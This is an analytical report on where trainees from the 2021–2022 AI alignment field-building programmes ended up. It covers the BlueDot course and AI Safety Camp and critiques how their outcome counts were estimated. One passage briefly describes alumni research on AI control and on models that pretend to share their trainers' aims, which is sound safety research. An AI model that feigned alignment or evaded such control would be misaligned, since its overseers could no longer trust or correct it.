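# Where the 2021–2022 AI alignment trainees ended up

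## The programmes of 2021–2022 and the fear of too many entrants

AI alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that includes all work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including policy work. Most people who build AI do what the safety field calls capabilities work, which mainly makes AI systems more powerful or more useful. In 2021 and 2022 there were perhaps 300 full-time technical safety researchers in the world, by one estimate, and tens of thousands of people in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind modern AI.

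The two groups knew each other well, so someone who arrived to work on safety could end up in the other group and keep the same friends. An August 2022 episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast compared this to a world where oil companies and environmental activists formed a single "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties, and where a bored activist might become a coal baron.

In 2021 and 2022, courses, camps, bootcamps and fellowships brought several hundred newcomers towards alignment research. People in the field call this field-building. Critics worried that the newcomers would find no jobs, or would end up building more capable AI. Others thought the field was far too small and that almost anyone able and willing should join.

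### From reading course to research job

The fullest account from the time is Chris Leong's *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* (December 2021). Leong talked to more than a dozen people who ran these programmes or had tried to make a career in the field. He warned that they were not a random sample and that he had been reluctant to take up the time of very senior people.

Reading courses were the broadest route into the field. The best known was AGI Safety Fundamentals, which a group in Cambridge started. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Participants read about why advanced AI might be dangerous and about the main research agendas, and had four weeks for their own project. Someone involved in the course told Leong that its organisers had not designed it to get people jobs or to teach machine learning.

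AI Safety Camp required more of its participants, who worked part-time in small teams on a research question, with a mentor to consult. Remmelt Ellen, one of its organisers, thought the main benefit was that people tried some research and found out where they could make progress, instead of wondering in the abstract whether they would be any good. He also said that teams often picked poor projects and that mentors often took little interest in participants' own ideas, so the organisers planned to have mentors propose the problems in the next round.

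Bootcamps taught engineering. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation in Berkeley, was setting up a bootcamp, later known as MLAB, to train strong Python programmers as machine-learning engineers. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood expected to hire two research engineers and one infrastructure engineer for every researcher, which explains why a research group would teach programmers.

Other programmes were mentored fellowships, where a trainee worked under an established researcher. The main one was MATS (ML Alignment Theory Scholars), which began as a pilot under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative with a single mentor, Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022) announced a second round with four weeks of part-time reading, a two-week trial with a mentor and, if that went well, eight weeks of research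 in Berkeley.

Nobody ran these programmes as a single sequence, but they did connect. Hubinger's 14 pilot trainees came from the Cambridge course. In the same 2022 announcement, the MATS organisers said they wanted applicants to know the field as well as someone who had completed that course, and to have some experience of technical research. The bootcamp was another way in, since it did not require the reading. The hope was that a fellowship would lead to a job at a research organisation or a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic), or to a grant for independent research. Independent research already looked insecure. Adam Shimi, who coordinated mentors for AI Safety Camp, told Leong that a first grant was easy to get but that nobody had a plan for long-term funding outside the labs.

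### Why mentors were scarce

Hubinger thought training was the hardest part of growing the field. A newcomer needs a working picture of how AI might go wrong, and in his view the easiest way to get one is to copy it from someone who already has it. Reading is not enough, because the newcomer has to test the picture by asking questions about it, so the teaching has to happen in conversation with one of the few people who have it.

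His own pilot shows roughly how much time mentoring takes. In the opening stage he gave each of 14 people half an hour a week. He then halved the group and gave each remaining person an hour. Each stage took seven hours of his week, not counting time spent reading the trainees' writing, even though the Stanford group handled interviews and logistics for him. The call for summer 2022 listed six mentors, and the call for the following winter, *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* (2022), listed 17.

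Bootcamps did not have this problem. In *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, Ryan Kidd (2023) pointed out that they could run at scale, and that other groups could copy them, because they needed machine-learning tutors, who were plentiful, rather than alignment researchers. Kidd was a physicist who had been a trainee in the MATS pilot and was by then helping to run the programme. He argued that the field lacked research leads, people with their own view of the danger and of what to do about it, who could direct others.

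This also affects jobs, because the people who can mentor trainees are usually the people who could manage new employees. Kidd thought Redwood had shrunk partly because it could not train or hire more research managers. Hubinger had said in 2021 that none of the existing organisations could grow quickly. JJ Hepburn of AI Safety Support, which advised people early in their careers, suspected that money was not the limiting factor and wanted somebody to ask the major organisations why they weren't twice as big. Shimi added that incentives discouraged people from fixing any of this, because only research, not field-building, helped them win funding.

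### The three fears

In May 2023 Kidd answered critics of programmes like his own in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*. He listed three complaints: that the programmes produced more aspiring researchers than there were jobs or training places; that they fed AI hype and trained people who would go on to advance capabilities; and that they diluted the quality of thinking in the field with "naive or overly deferent viewpoints". He called the concerns real and important. He did not name the critics, but versions of each complaint had appeared earlier.

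Worry about jobs also comes up throughout Leong's interviews, but there the complaint was that the field had too few places. Shimi described a chicken-and-egg problem in which there was plenty of money for safety research but not enough places to do it, while founding a new organisation took experienced people, who were also scarce. One anonymous interviewee had found trying to enter the field demoralising and had received hardly any feedback. None of these interviewees proposed training fewer people. Kidd replied in the same spirit in 2023, writing that some alumni had founded teams that were now hiring and that he expected more funders and organisations to arrive.

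The clearest early statement of the fear about capabilities comes from Janus, a researcher with the open research collective EleutherAI, who was considering whether to persuade mainstream AI researchers to care about alignment. Janus feared that each new alignment researcher would come with the attention of "many more capabilities researchers". Janus also granted that so many people were already working on capabilities that a few more might hardly matter, and worried more that a giant technology company or a government would take notice.

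In a comment under Kidd's later essay *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), someone who had helped MIRI recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020 described the participant he had most obviously influenced. That person arrived uninterested in AI safety, left saying they would work on it, and a few months later quit a job outside machine learning to do capabilities work at OpenAI. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm. This single case shows that recruiting for AI safety could lead someone into capabilities work, but not how often it did.

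Kidd based his defence on who his trainees were. The median MATS scholar was a master's or doctoral student in a technical subject, only a tenth were undergraduates, and he believed most would have gone into AI anyway. He also thought one extra safety researcher was worth several capabilities researchers. The argument that most trainees would have entered AI anyway seems reasonable for MATS, but it is much weaker for reading courses and introductory workshops, which are partly meant to reach people who were not heading for AI, like the person who went to OpenAI.

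The dilution complaint has the most specific source, a 2022 memo of which no public copy seems to exist. Kidd mentioned it in the 2025 essay, where he called it influential and said it opposed "mass movement building" because that would lower the quality of the field. When Haimes interviewed him in 2026 for the podcast *Into AI Safety*, he recalled the title as "against current mass movement building" and described two arguments. One was that the field was too young to take in many people who did not know what they were talking about, because they would publish bad ideas and the public would pick them up. The other was that early choices about research directions have outsized effects later. The memo is known only through these two accounts, and Kidd named no author. He presented its objection as one about quality and did not mention a shortage of jobs in either account.

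Kidd disagreed with the argument about low-quality entrants but took the argument about early choices seriously. For the summer 2022 round, he had picked mentors whose writing impressed him or who happened to be around the same Berkeley offices. When the programme then got funding for 60 trainees, choosing mentors this way seemed to him an arbitrary way to steer a field, so he set up a panel of experienced researchers to advise on mentors instead.

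Others had similar worries at the time. Hepburn was open to funding weaker researchers but wanted to keep them somewhat apart, perhaps in a separate office, so that they would not pull the community down. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, first drafted in December 2022, raised the concern that organisers might promote compelling but flawed arguments for AI safety and neglect opposing ones.

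Kidd's phrase "naive or overly deferent" combines two problems that are hard to solve together, because the obvious way to become less naive is to learn from someone experienced, which is also how people become deferential. A commenter on Leong's interviews argued that if Bob tells Alice what to work on, the field loses any new idea she might have had, but if Carol tells her to think for herself, she will probably think what most newcomers think.

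People were still arguing about dilution in 2025. Kidd said he did not really understand the concern, and argued that the field should let many people in at the bottom and enforce high standards for grants and later programmes. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, replied that people who do not meet those standards stay around, come to feel that the field owes them something, and learn to look good to whoever is judging. Another commenter added that filtering takes up skilled people's time, and that beginners need strong peers well before they reach the selective stage. Kidd answered that MATS had raised its bar every year without feeling much pressure from the people it rejected. Nobody in the exchange had a good measure of the field's quality of thought, and it is hard to see what one would look like. Career records provide a much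 more direct test of the other two fears.

### The view that the field was too small

Many of the people Leong spoke to wanted the field to grow. Leong sensibly discounted this, since so many people were trying to enter the field that a proposal to expand it was almost bound to be popular, but the arguments for growth are still worth considering.

One anonymous interviewee argued that bad researchers with grants could not be the field's main problem, because removing the worst 5% of alignment researchers would remove only about ten people. In the interviewee's view, there "simply aren't enough people working on alignment". Spending $10 billion, which the interviewee considered reasonable, would pay for more than 166,000 years of work at $60,000 a year. Spread over 25 years, that would support some 6,700 people at a time, compared with roughly 200 then. The interviewee would have funded anyone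 who could understand the concepts and was willing to really try, and would have raised the bar only once the field had about 10,000 people. The calculation depends on somebody being able to train and direct them all.

Janus thought each new researcher was still adding more than the last, because there were so many unexplored directions and people's work sparked ideas in others. Kidd made a related case in his 2023 memo for running many research efforts in parallel. If powerful AI was coming soon, the existing teams might not have time to work through the problem in sequence, and several agendas that would fail for different reasons were safer than one. In 2025, Kidd remarked that the frontier labs had grown two- or threefold every year since the memo against movement building, apparently without worrying about dilution. Habryka replied that this growth had been bad for the world and was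 not an example to follow.

### What a surplus would mean

"More aspiring researchers than jobs" can mean three different things, and any one of them can be true without the others.

"Too many entrants" can mean that more people apply than there are posts, which is true of nearly every attractive job. Counts of applications and vacancies would show this surplus, but one person may send out ten applications, and a low acceptance rate also reflects how many unsuitable people apply. In the introduction to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview with Kidd on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host Nathan Labenz described the field as still hard to break into even though many organisations were hiring, and both can be true at once.

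A surplus of talent, meaning more people able to do the work well than funded posts for them, would be more serious. The evidence for it has to come from employers, who can report whether they turn away finalists they would have hired with more money or more managers, or leave posts open because nobody is good enough. Their reports are not quite enough, because hiring can miss ability. Hepburn thought reviewers worried more about taking a bad candidate than about losing a good one, and that some capable people had no way of showing their ability. So it also helps to look at what happens when a new post appears. According to Kidd, when the researcher Vivek Hebbar joined MIRI, the institute immediately hired five people despite a long hiring freeze. This is slight evidence that people worth hiring had been available and that MIRI had lacked someone to lead them.

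The remaining possibility is that some trainees were stranded, meaning they went through a programme and never found safety work. Counting them requires following a whole cohort (everyone who took part in one round) for several years, including those who ignore the follow-up survey, who may well be the ones who left. The reason for leaving also matters, because someone who finishes a reading course and decides that alignment is not for them is not stranded. Richard, one of Leong's interviewees, is closer to being stranded, since he had held funding for safety research, had left the field, and named money as the biggest barrier. The count can also change a good deal with the definition of success. Kidd considered alumni who went back to academia or industry successful if they did more alignment-relevant work there or picked up skills that could get them hired into alignment later.

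## The 2022 AI Safety Fundamentals alignment course

The Cambridge reading course grew out of a group that met in 2020 to discuss technical papers, the only regular AI safety activity in the city. Newcomers could not follow the discussions and did not return, while people who knew the subject kept explaining the same basics. Dewi Erwan, an organiser in the Cambridge branch of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge. Ngo offered to put the readings into a proper order.

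In early 2021 they tested the course on ten people who led AI safety groups elsewhere, with Ngo and Evan Hubinger taking five each. That summer they opened it to anyone online. Erwan expected about 50 applications and received more than 250. Around 170 people took part, according to *Contribute by facilitating the AGI Safety Fundamentals* (2021), a notice recruiting discussion leaders for the next round.

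That next round began in January 2022, and it is the one whose participants the organisers later traced. In August 2022 the same team founded a non-profit, BlueDot Impact, to run the course, which they came to call AI Safety Fundamentals.

### Eight weeks of reading

In *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*, Richard Ngo (2021) described how the course would work. Groups of four to six people with similar backgrounds would meet with a facilitator for an hour and a half each week, after up to about two hours of reading. An optional opening week would cover the basics of machine learning.

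In the first half, participants read about the difficulty of writing down a reward that captures what people want, and the worry that a system trained on a good reward may still pursue something else. The second half covered proposed remedies, such as training AI on human judgements of its behaviour, or splitting a task that is too big for a person to check into pieces that a person can check. One week covered other approaches, including interpretability (trying to work out what happens inside a neural network), and another covered governance, before the four-week project at the end.

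A first-round participant commented on Ngo's announcement that the required readings on goals now assumed an AGI would have large-scale goals. The commenter had believed this too, until an earlier version of the course showed them it was not logically necessary. Ngo agreed and swapped in a reading that argued the point.

For the 2022 round, BlueDot Impact reported 450 applications and 342 offers, or about three offers for every four applications, at a cost of roughly £440 per student. A shortage of experienced people limited this reading course, as it did the mentored fellowships. The organisers struggled to find enough facilitators and sent last-minute messages to people they knew. At four to six people per group, 342 students need between 57 and 86 groups. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the whole field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022.

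### Tracing 342 people

Two years later, BlueDot tried to find out where the participants had ended up. Staff reviewed the application forms, which had asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety, and career plans. They judged that 18 people, or 5%, were already working on AI safety when they applied. They then checked each person's LinkedIn page, personal website and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and sent alumni a survey in January 2024. They found 123 people working on AI safety about full time, 105 more than at the start.

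BlueDot gives 123 out of 342 as 37% in both the title and the text, but the correct figure is 36%. The difference is too small to matter.

Subtracting 18 from 123 gives the number of newcomers, 105, only if all 18 were still in the field two years later. If three of them had left, there would have been 108 newcomers. Erwan later sorted the 105 by what they had written in their applications, so presumably all 18 had stayed, but BlueDot did not confirm it.

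Even so, the 105 people from this one online course equal about a quarter of the estimated size of the entire field in 2022. Many of them found positions, which is evidence against the fear that newcomers would have nowhere to go. It is less clear how secure those positions were, because BlueDot gave no breakdown by employer or type of work. The count might include both permanent jobs at frontier labs and six-month grants for independent research. Adding the 123 to the totals of other programmes would also double-count people who took this course and then went on to a fellowship.

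BlueDot did not count the other 219 people, nearly two-thirds of the total, as full-time safety workers, and it published nothing about them. Some were probably still studying, since the median age in the summer 2021 round was 24. Others may have worked on safety part-time. Some surely decided that the field was not for them, and one participant in the summer 2021 round told the organisers that the course had made them more certain of this. There is no way to tell how many of the 219 wanted safety work but never found it.

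The same gap leaves open whether the course led people into capabilities work. Critics warned the organisers early on that it would draw attention to AGI and inspire some people to build it. The organisers replied that most applicants expressed a genuine interest in safety, and that after the release of ChatGPT a course could add little to the publicity AGI was already getting. The second argument does not apply to the 2022 cohort, who took the course months before ChatGPT came out. BlueDot's staff looked up all 342 people, so they must have seen many of their job titles, and a tally of where the 219 worked would have answered the critics better than either argument.

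### How far to trust the count

Someone's motives are hard to infer from a LinkedIn page, and BlueDot published no rule for deciding what counted. An engineer at a frontier lab could describe the same job as safety work or as product development. The count could also miss people, such as a civil servant who works on AI policy and may have no public profile. The survey should have helped with both problems, but BlueDot did not publish how many people answered it. This is normal for the field. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes and found that only two published a response rate for the survey behind their results. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes.

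The people making these judgements had also run the course, and they needed money. The count appeared on BlueDot Impact's *Blog* on 20 May 2024, three weeks before a post titled "Case for Support: 2024-2026". In August, according to Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact* (2024), Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a grant of about $2.5 million. These interests are a reason to want somebody else to repeat the search, but they don't make the figures wrong, and BlueDot's unflattering account of how it used to run the course suggests it wasn't set on making itself look good.

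BlueDot Impact admitted that in 2022 it had "no idea" whether people were doing the readings or who came to each session. Some facilitators reported attendance on a form, but most of the time people ignored it. This had not changed by the start of 2023, according to *Who we are*, its review of that year. So the 342 are people who received an offer, although BlueDot also calls them participants. Someone who accepted a place, skipped every session and found a safety job in 2023 would be counted among its 123 "graduates".

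About 120 of the 168 participants in the summer 2021 round, or 71%, attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. If the 2022 round was similar, roughly 100 of the 342 missed more than a quarter of theirs. Counting everybody who got an offer can be reasonable. Medical researchers often count every patient they assigned to a treatment, including those who stopped taking it, so that dropouts cannot make the treatment look better than it is. But they compare those patients with a control group, which BlueDot did not have.

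When Erwan posted the results on LessWrong in June 2024, the original title of *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024) described the alumni as "having an impact". One reader objected that BlueDot had measured how many people identified themselves as working on AI safety, which is not the same as having an impact, and that people can do a lot of good in other jobs. The reader liked the course but thought the marketing tone made the post hard to trust. Erwan changed the title to "working on AI safety". This was the right correction, because the count doesn't measure whether the 123 were doing good work.

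### Would they have come anyway?

BlueDot split the 105 newcomers by what they had written in their applications. Eighty-five had already wanted to work in AI safety and had at least tentative plans for getting there. For them, BlueDot claimed only that the course had helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had expressed no interest in a safety career and had either planned something else or done no career planning. BlueDot compared their January 2022 plans with their later careers and survey answers, and believed that most of them would not have been working in AI safety without the course.

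The same post's conclusion gives the figure as 20, not "most of the 20". If 20 is correct, it is 5.8% of the 342, or about one in six of those working in safety in 2024.

There is a decent argument that the course had a real effect on the 20. Applicants to an AI safety course have every reason to sound keen on a career in the field, and after the 2021 round the organisers suspected that people would exaggerate on the form. Applicants who still expressed no interest in such a career were probably being honest. By the same argument, BlueDot may have claimed too little credit for the 85. If some of them were exaggerating, or would have dropped their tentative plans without the course, it deserves some credit for them too.

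Still, having no plan in January 2022 is different from being set on another career. A student with no plan who was curious enough about AI safety to apply for an eight-week course might have entered the field anyway. Interest in AI also surged after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the same estimate that put the field at 400 full-time workers that year put it at 1,100 by 2025. Some of the 20 would surely have noticed AI safety in 2023 without the course. The case for the course is much stronger for people who had planned another career, but BlueDot gave no separate figures for them and for people who had planned nothing.

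It also did not publish how many of the 342 had started out with no interest in a safety career, which matters for judging the course's effect. If there were 40 of them, half went into the field, and it is hard to believe that so many would have done so without the course. If there were 200, only a tenth did, and that many young technical people who were curious about AI might well have entered the field anyway.

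Jamie Bernardi, who ran the course with Erwan, was more pessimistic. Thomas-Walters quotes Bernardi writing in 2024 that people take such a course because the topic already interests them, "so you'll never know the counterfactual". An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp raised the same doubt about that programme's conversion rate. None of the 17 programmes in the audit had published a comparison group.

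Thomas-Walters thinks programmes could cheaply measure their effect better by comparing the applicants they narrowly rejected with those they narrowly accepted. BlueDot could have done something like this for 2022, because it turned away 108 people and had their details. The comparison would have been rough. BlueDot accepted three-quarters of applicants, so those 108 were presumably the weakest quarter and would probably have had worse careers in the field with or without the course. This would have made the course look better than it was.

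There are also too few rejected applicants to detect a small effect. With 108 of them and 342 participants, chance alone could shift the gap between the two groups by about ten percentage points in either direction. If 20 people entered the field only because of the course, the gap would be less than six points. The comparison could therefore have shown whether the course was responsible for most of the 105 newcomers, but not whether it was responsible for 20 or none. It would still have been worth doing, because a rate as high as 25% or 30% among the rejected applicants would have shown that most of the rise from 5% to 36% had little to do with the course.

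Comparing careers would also not show whether the course made the field grow, which matters more if the field really had too many entrants. In the audit, Thomas-Walters argued that a placement makes the field grow only if nobody equally good would otherwise have filled the role. If each of the 20 took a post that another strong candidate wanted, the course changed who worked in AI safety but left the amount of work about the same. Only employers can say whether that happened, and BlueDot's method did not involve asking them.

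### What each entrant cost

The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 for 342 students. That is about £1,400 for each of the 105 additional safety workers and about £7,500 for each of the 20 people who supposedly would not have entered the field without it. If "most of the 20" means only 11 people, the latter figure rises to nearly £13,700.

The total looks plausible. The organisers offered facilitators £800, so if each led a single group, facilitators alone would have cost between £46,000 and £69,000. Two staff members spent two weeks on applications, and one spent another three months on logistics. The total excludes the students' time. *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, the call for the 2023 course, put the commitment at around four hours a week. Over eight weeks, for 342 people, that would come to nearly 11,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. The total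 also excludes the degrees, fellowships and grants that came between the course and the job. Other people paid for these, and graduates needed them because an eight-week reading course cannot turn someone into a researcher.

Even if only five of the 20 would have stayed out of the field without the course, it would have cost about £30,000 for each of them, well below the $60,000 a year that one of Leong's interviewees allowed for a single researcher. The course would still be a bargain if those five did useful work that nobody else would have done.

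The course might have added as much again by helping the 85 people who had already planned to enter the field do so sooner. One commenter on the audit objected that a programme can do good this way even if the people would have entered anyway. Thomas-Walters agreed that speed is worth paying for but called it a separate claim that needs its own evidence. BlueDot gave no estimate of the time saved. If the course brought each of the 85 forward by six months, it added more than 40 years of work, about as much as 20 additional people could have done in the two years between the course and the survey. If it saved each of them two weeks, it added about three years of work.

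### BlueDot's later figures

BlueDot has grown a lot since then. BlueDot Impact's *About us* says the organization has trained more than 10,000 people and raised $71 million. It also gives the 2022 course a round 400 participants, more than the 342 offers. The difference may come from the separate governance course, which the career count did not cover.

BlueDot Impact's claims about careers have become vaguer as it has grown. Its *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* aims to identify improvements for future rounds and does not try to measure impact. In a job advertisement from the summer of 2025, *(Senior) AI Governance Specialist*, BlueDot said that "around 1,000 graduates" out of more than 5,000, or about one in five, were in high-impact jobs. By November 2026 it was telling prospective students that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months". Thomas-Walters criticised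 this claim because BlueDot had published no definition of an impactful role, no denominator and no method. One reader found it hard to believe that such a prominent programme had no better evidence to offer.

These later figures cannot show whether the course got better or worse at bringing people into AI safety, because BlueDot now also teaches biosecurity, an "impactful role" may have nothing to do with AI, and six months is much shorter than two years. The 2024 post has gaps, but it was at least based on looking up every person on a list of names. BlueDot has not published a follow-up on those 342 people, so the record of their careers stops in early 2024.

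## AI Safety Camp, 2020 to 2022

The part-time volunteer teams at AI Safety Camp each spent some weeks on one research project. In *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022), Charlie Steiner, an independent alignment researcher who had interviewed participants and mentors, put the commitment at about a hundred hours. One team in the 2021 camp studied whether more modular neural networks would be easier to interpret. According to *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*, the teams presented their findings to each other over an online weekend at the end. By then, some had published a paper or a blog post, and most were continuing their work.

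The first three camps, in 2018 and 2019, met in person in Spain and the Czech Republic. The organisers planned the fourth for Toronto but moved it online, and the next two were online as well.

| Camp | Dates | Applied | Accepted | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1–10 May 2020 | 36 | 32 | 24 |
| 5 | 23 January–30 May 2021 | 39 | 23 | 22 |
| 6 | 15 January–5 June 2022 | 229 | 49 | 45 |

Applications rose almost sixfold between camps 5 and 6, and the share of applicants who got in fell from about three-fifths to about a fifth. By early 2022, far more people wanted this kind of training than there were places. Camp 6 was also the first of the three in which mentors chose the topics, a change the organisers had told Leong they intended to make. A seventh camp, in October 2022, was a small invitation-only retreat near Prague.

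### A study the organisers paid for

In January 2024 Arb Research, a research consultancy, published an assessment of the camp, disclosing at the top that the organisers had commissioned it. Arb's co-founder Gavin Leech had also attended the camp, and Arb presented him in the assessment as a typical researcher the camp had produced. The organisers' list of alumni careers, which Arb quoted, includes two founders of Arb.

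Leech stepped back from the work and gave it to Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp. Holton's co-author, Misha Yagudin, had taken part in early camps. Ellen, the camp organiser, thought all this was reason enough to treat the report with some scepticism.

One of Arb's two sources was a survey of people from every camp, which got 24 replies, about 10% of the 249 participants. Seventeen of the 24 fell into a single category that covers both research jobs and side projects in AI safety. One person had left the field and one was still hoping to work in it. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment work, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going.

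Arb also looked up 101 participants from camps 4 to 6, because people with strong feelings about a programme are the most likely to answer a survey about it. It chose those camps because enough time had passed to see what people did next, and because all three were online and so easier to compare. Arb found 21 people who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project and anything that grew out of it. Removing those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

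Arb's figure of 101 is higher than the 91 people who took part in the three camps. Arb probably traced some people who were accepted but never turned up, much as BlueDot counted everyone it had offered a place. The organisers had accepted 104 people, and Arb's figure of 32 participants for camp 4 matches the number accepted. Collaborators from outside the camp could also explain the gap. The difference matters little, since eight people are 7.9% of 101 and 8.8% of 91.

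### From 1.6% to 16.7%

The conversion rate in this study varies widely depending on what one assumes about the people who did not reply. Four of the 24 respondents, or 16.7%, called the camp pivotal. That rate would hold for the whole camp only if the 225 people who did not reply were like those who did, and they almost certainly were not. At the other extreme, Arb assumed that the camp had converted none of the 225, which gives a rate of 4 out of 249, or 1.6%.

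(Later in the study Arb refers to five respondents who called the camp pivotal. With five, the range would run from 2.0% to 20.8%.)

The 1.6% figure is too low if Arb was right about the eight people it found by looking. Eight out of 249 is 3.2%, even if no one from the other camps changed direction. Arb considered 7.9% the most reasonable of its figures because it did not depend on who had answered the survey. For future camps run in the same way, Arb estimated 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

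Arb's estimate is too confident. With eight successes among 101 people, chance alone gives a 70% range of roughly 5% to 11%, so the estimate makes almost no allowance for Arb having misjudged the eight. Those judgements were difficult because, as Arb pointed out, the camp drew people who were already interested in AI safety, so someone who started publishing after it might have done so anyway. Arb could also have excluded people whom the camp did convert.

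Still, Holton had expected almost everyone to be on the way into the field already, and he was surprised by how many researchers seemed to owe their position to the camp. The result is close to the roughly 6% that BlueDot credited to its 2022 course, though neither Arb nor BlueDot had a comparison group. Camp 6 would have been a good source for one, because the organisers turned away 180 applicants, and looking them up would have taken less than twice the work Arb did on the 101.

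### What a count of publications misses

Publications are easy to find and take less judgement to interpret than a LinkedIn page, but much safety work doesn't produce any. An engineer who builds tools for other people's experiments may never appear as an author, and someone who advises a government on AI may write only internal memos. Arb could find no written work on AI, not even a blog post, by 34 of the 101 people. Some of them had surely left the field or never really started, but the 34 could also include engineers and policy staff.

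The organisers' list of positions gives some idea of what such a count leaves out. It covers all the camps since 2018 and includes about 22 jobs, at least 13 founders of organisations, and a dozen internships, scholarships and contracts. Several were at governance organisations, such as GovAI and the Future Society. In *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, the organisers warned that these were only the positions they knew about, and that many alumni were doing PhDs or independent research. The list counts positions, so one person may appear more than once.

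The founders are relevant to the feared surplus because some of them created jobs for other people. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that started in 2023, accounts for two founders and four jobs on the list. Other alumni depended on grants, which were mostly small. *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* lists about $189,000 in grants for projects that began at camps 4 to 6, of which $125,000 went to one project on modularity. The remaining $64,000 is less than the $80,000 that Arb took as the usual cost of one researcher for a year.

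Timing also makes the count too low. Camp 6 supplied about half of the participants and ended in June 2022, roughly a year and a half before the study came out. Someone who left the camp determined to do safety research, spent a year studying machine learning and then began a first project would have had no finished work by January 2024.

Arb's filter probably excluded some real converts too. It removed everyone with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, including anyone who switched from ordinary machine-learning research to safety because of the camp. The filter may have wrongly excluded Lucius Bushnaq, who took part in camp 6. Arb considered him the most impactful of the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal. But it ranked someone else first among the eight people it had identified by tracing, so Bushnaq was probably not one of the eight.

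The publication count is nearly useless for checking the fear that newcomers would end up in capabilities work. Arb counted publications "relating to AI/AIS" (AIS means AI safety), so a paper on making a model more powerful could qualify someone for the 21. It reported that 48 of the 101 had published something in AI or AI safety (it gave this as 48.5%, but it is 47.5%) and did not separate the two. Arb declined to assess the quality of anyone's research, partly because it is often unclear how much a piece of work contributes to safety and how much to capabilities. That is a fair reason not to grade papers, but Arb could still have sorted the obvious cases, and doing so would have been useful.

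The organisers' list doesn't settle this either. It includes only five positions at frontier labs: one job and two internships at DeepMind, one job at OpenAI and one contract at Anthropic. But the organisers were listing successes for potential donors, so they had little reason to include an alumnus who went on to make language models faster.

Learning that research did not suit them was also a kind of success for participants, but neither the count nor the list records it. Ellen thought that about 35% of what the early camps offered participants was a chance to test whether the work suited them, 30% was a way to signal ability to others, and only 15% was the research itself. Arb's study doesn't distinguish people who learned that research did not suit them from people who wanted a safety job and couldn't get one, so it can't show how many of the camp's alumni were in the second group. Arb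 listed the reasons people did not enter the field, including a lack of interest or funding, as a subject for further research.

### The named alumni

Arb named a few people as examples of researchers the camp had helped to produce, and four of them can be traced to 2026 or close to it.

Arb cited Fabien Roger as an example of the general standard among the eight. He was then at Redwood Research and has since moved to Anthropic. According to his undated MATS profile, he works there on AI control, which means keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they try to, and on models that pretend to share their trainers' aims.

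Arb ranked Alex Mallen highest among the eight. He was at EleutherAI at the time, and MATS's *Alex Mallen* now lists him at Redwood, Roger's old employer. In May 2026 he was still publishing, on the risks from AI systems that seek whatever their training rewards.

Bushnaq was a research scientist at Apollo when Arb wrote. In May 2026 Goodfire, an interpretability research company, listed him as first author of a summary of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), so he has presumably moved there. The paper describes a way to break a language model's parameters into small components with recognisable functions, such as closing a bracket, and to edit them by hand to change how the model works. In August 2026 Bushnaq published a post on why alignment might fail to generalise.

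Rai Pokorny, whose first name also appears as Michael, was a software engineer at Google before the camp and later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company dissolved in 2024. Arb thought the camp had probably played a smaller part in his career. He was still at OpenAI in March 2026, when he co-wrote *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a dataset for training models to decide whose instructions to follow when a developer, a user and an outside tool conflict. Training on it raised a small model's average robustness from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests.

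All four were still doing research related to safety at least two years after the study, and three had apparently changed employers without leaving the field. This is good evidence that a camp participant could end up with a lasting career, but it doesn't show how many did, because Arb picked these people for having done well. Arb would have picked the same eight whether the other 93 participants had done badly or almost as well. Arb called Roger representative, but he is representative only of those eight.

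An alumnus of camp 6 who had joined Apollo wrote in early 2024 that he thought four of the six people on its interpretability team had been to one of the camps. This is striking, but it doesn't show what share of camp participants got jobs, so it doesn't address the fear of a surplus.

### Objections and replies

The study came out when the organisers had run out of savings to live on. They told readers that there would be no tenth camp without new funding, and discussion of this appeal turned to the evidence.

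One reader objected that the assessment was not independent because the organisers had paid for it. The organisers replied that they had asked for an honest evaluation, had not tried to influence it, and were unlikely to hire Arb again, so Arb had little reason to flatter them. Another reader was unpersuaded, arguing that people feel indebted to whoever pays them and rarely criticise a client in public. That reader is probably right about the incentive, but Arb published a rate as low as 1.6% and explained how it got there, so anyone who distrusts its preferred range can choose another.

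The first reader also thought Arb had measured the wrong thing, because if a few researchers do most of the valuable work, the number of new researchers matters less than the total value of what they produce. By that standard the camp's recent record looked poor, since all but two of the papers the organisers had listed dated from 2021 or earlier. Linda Linsefors, another organiser, answered that the list covered only papers directly from camp projects, and that most of the value lay in what people learned and did later. She agreed that counting alumni's later research was reasonable, and had asked Arb to interview the most successful alumni for a second report, which could show how much the camp had mattered to them but would not give a conversion rate.

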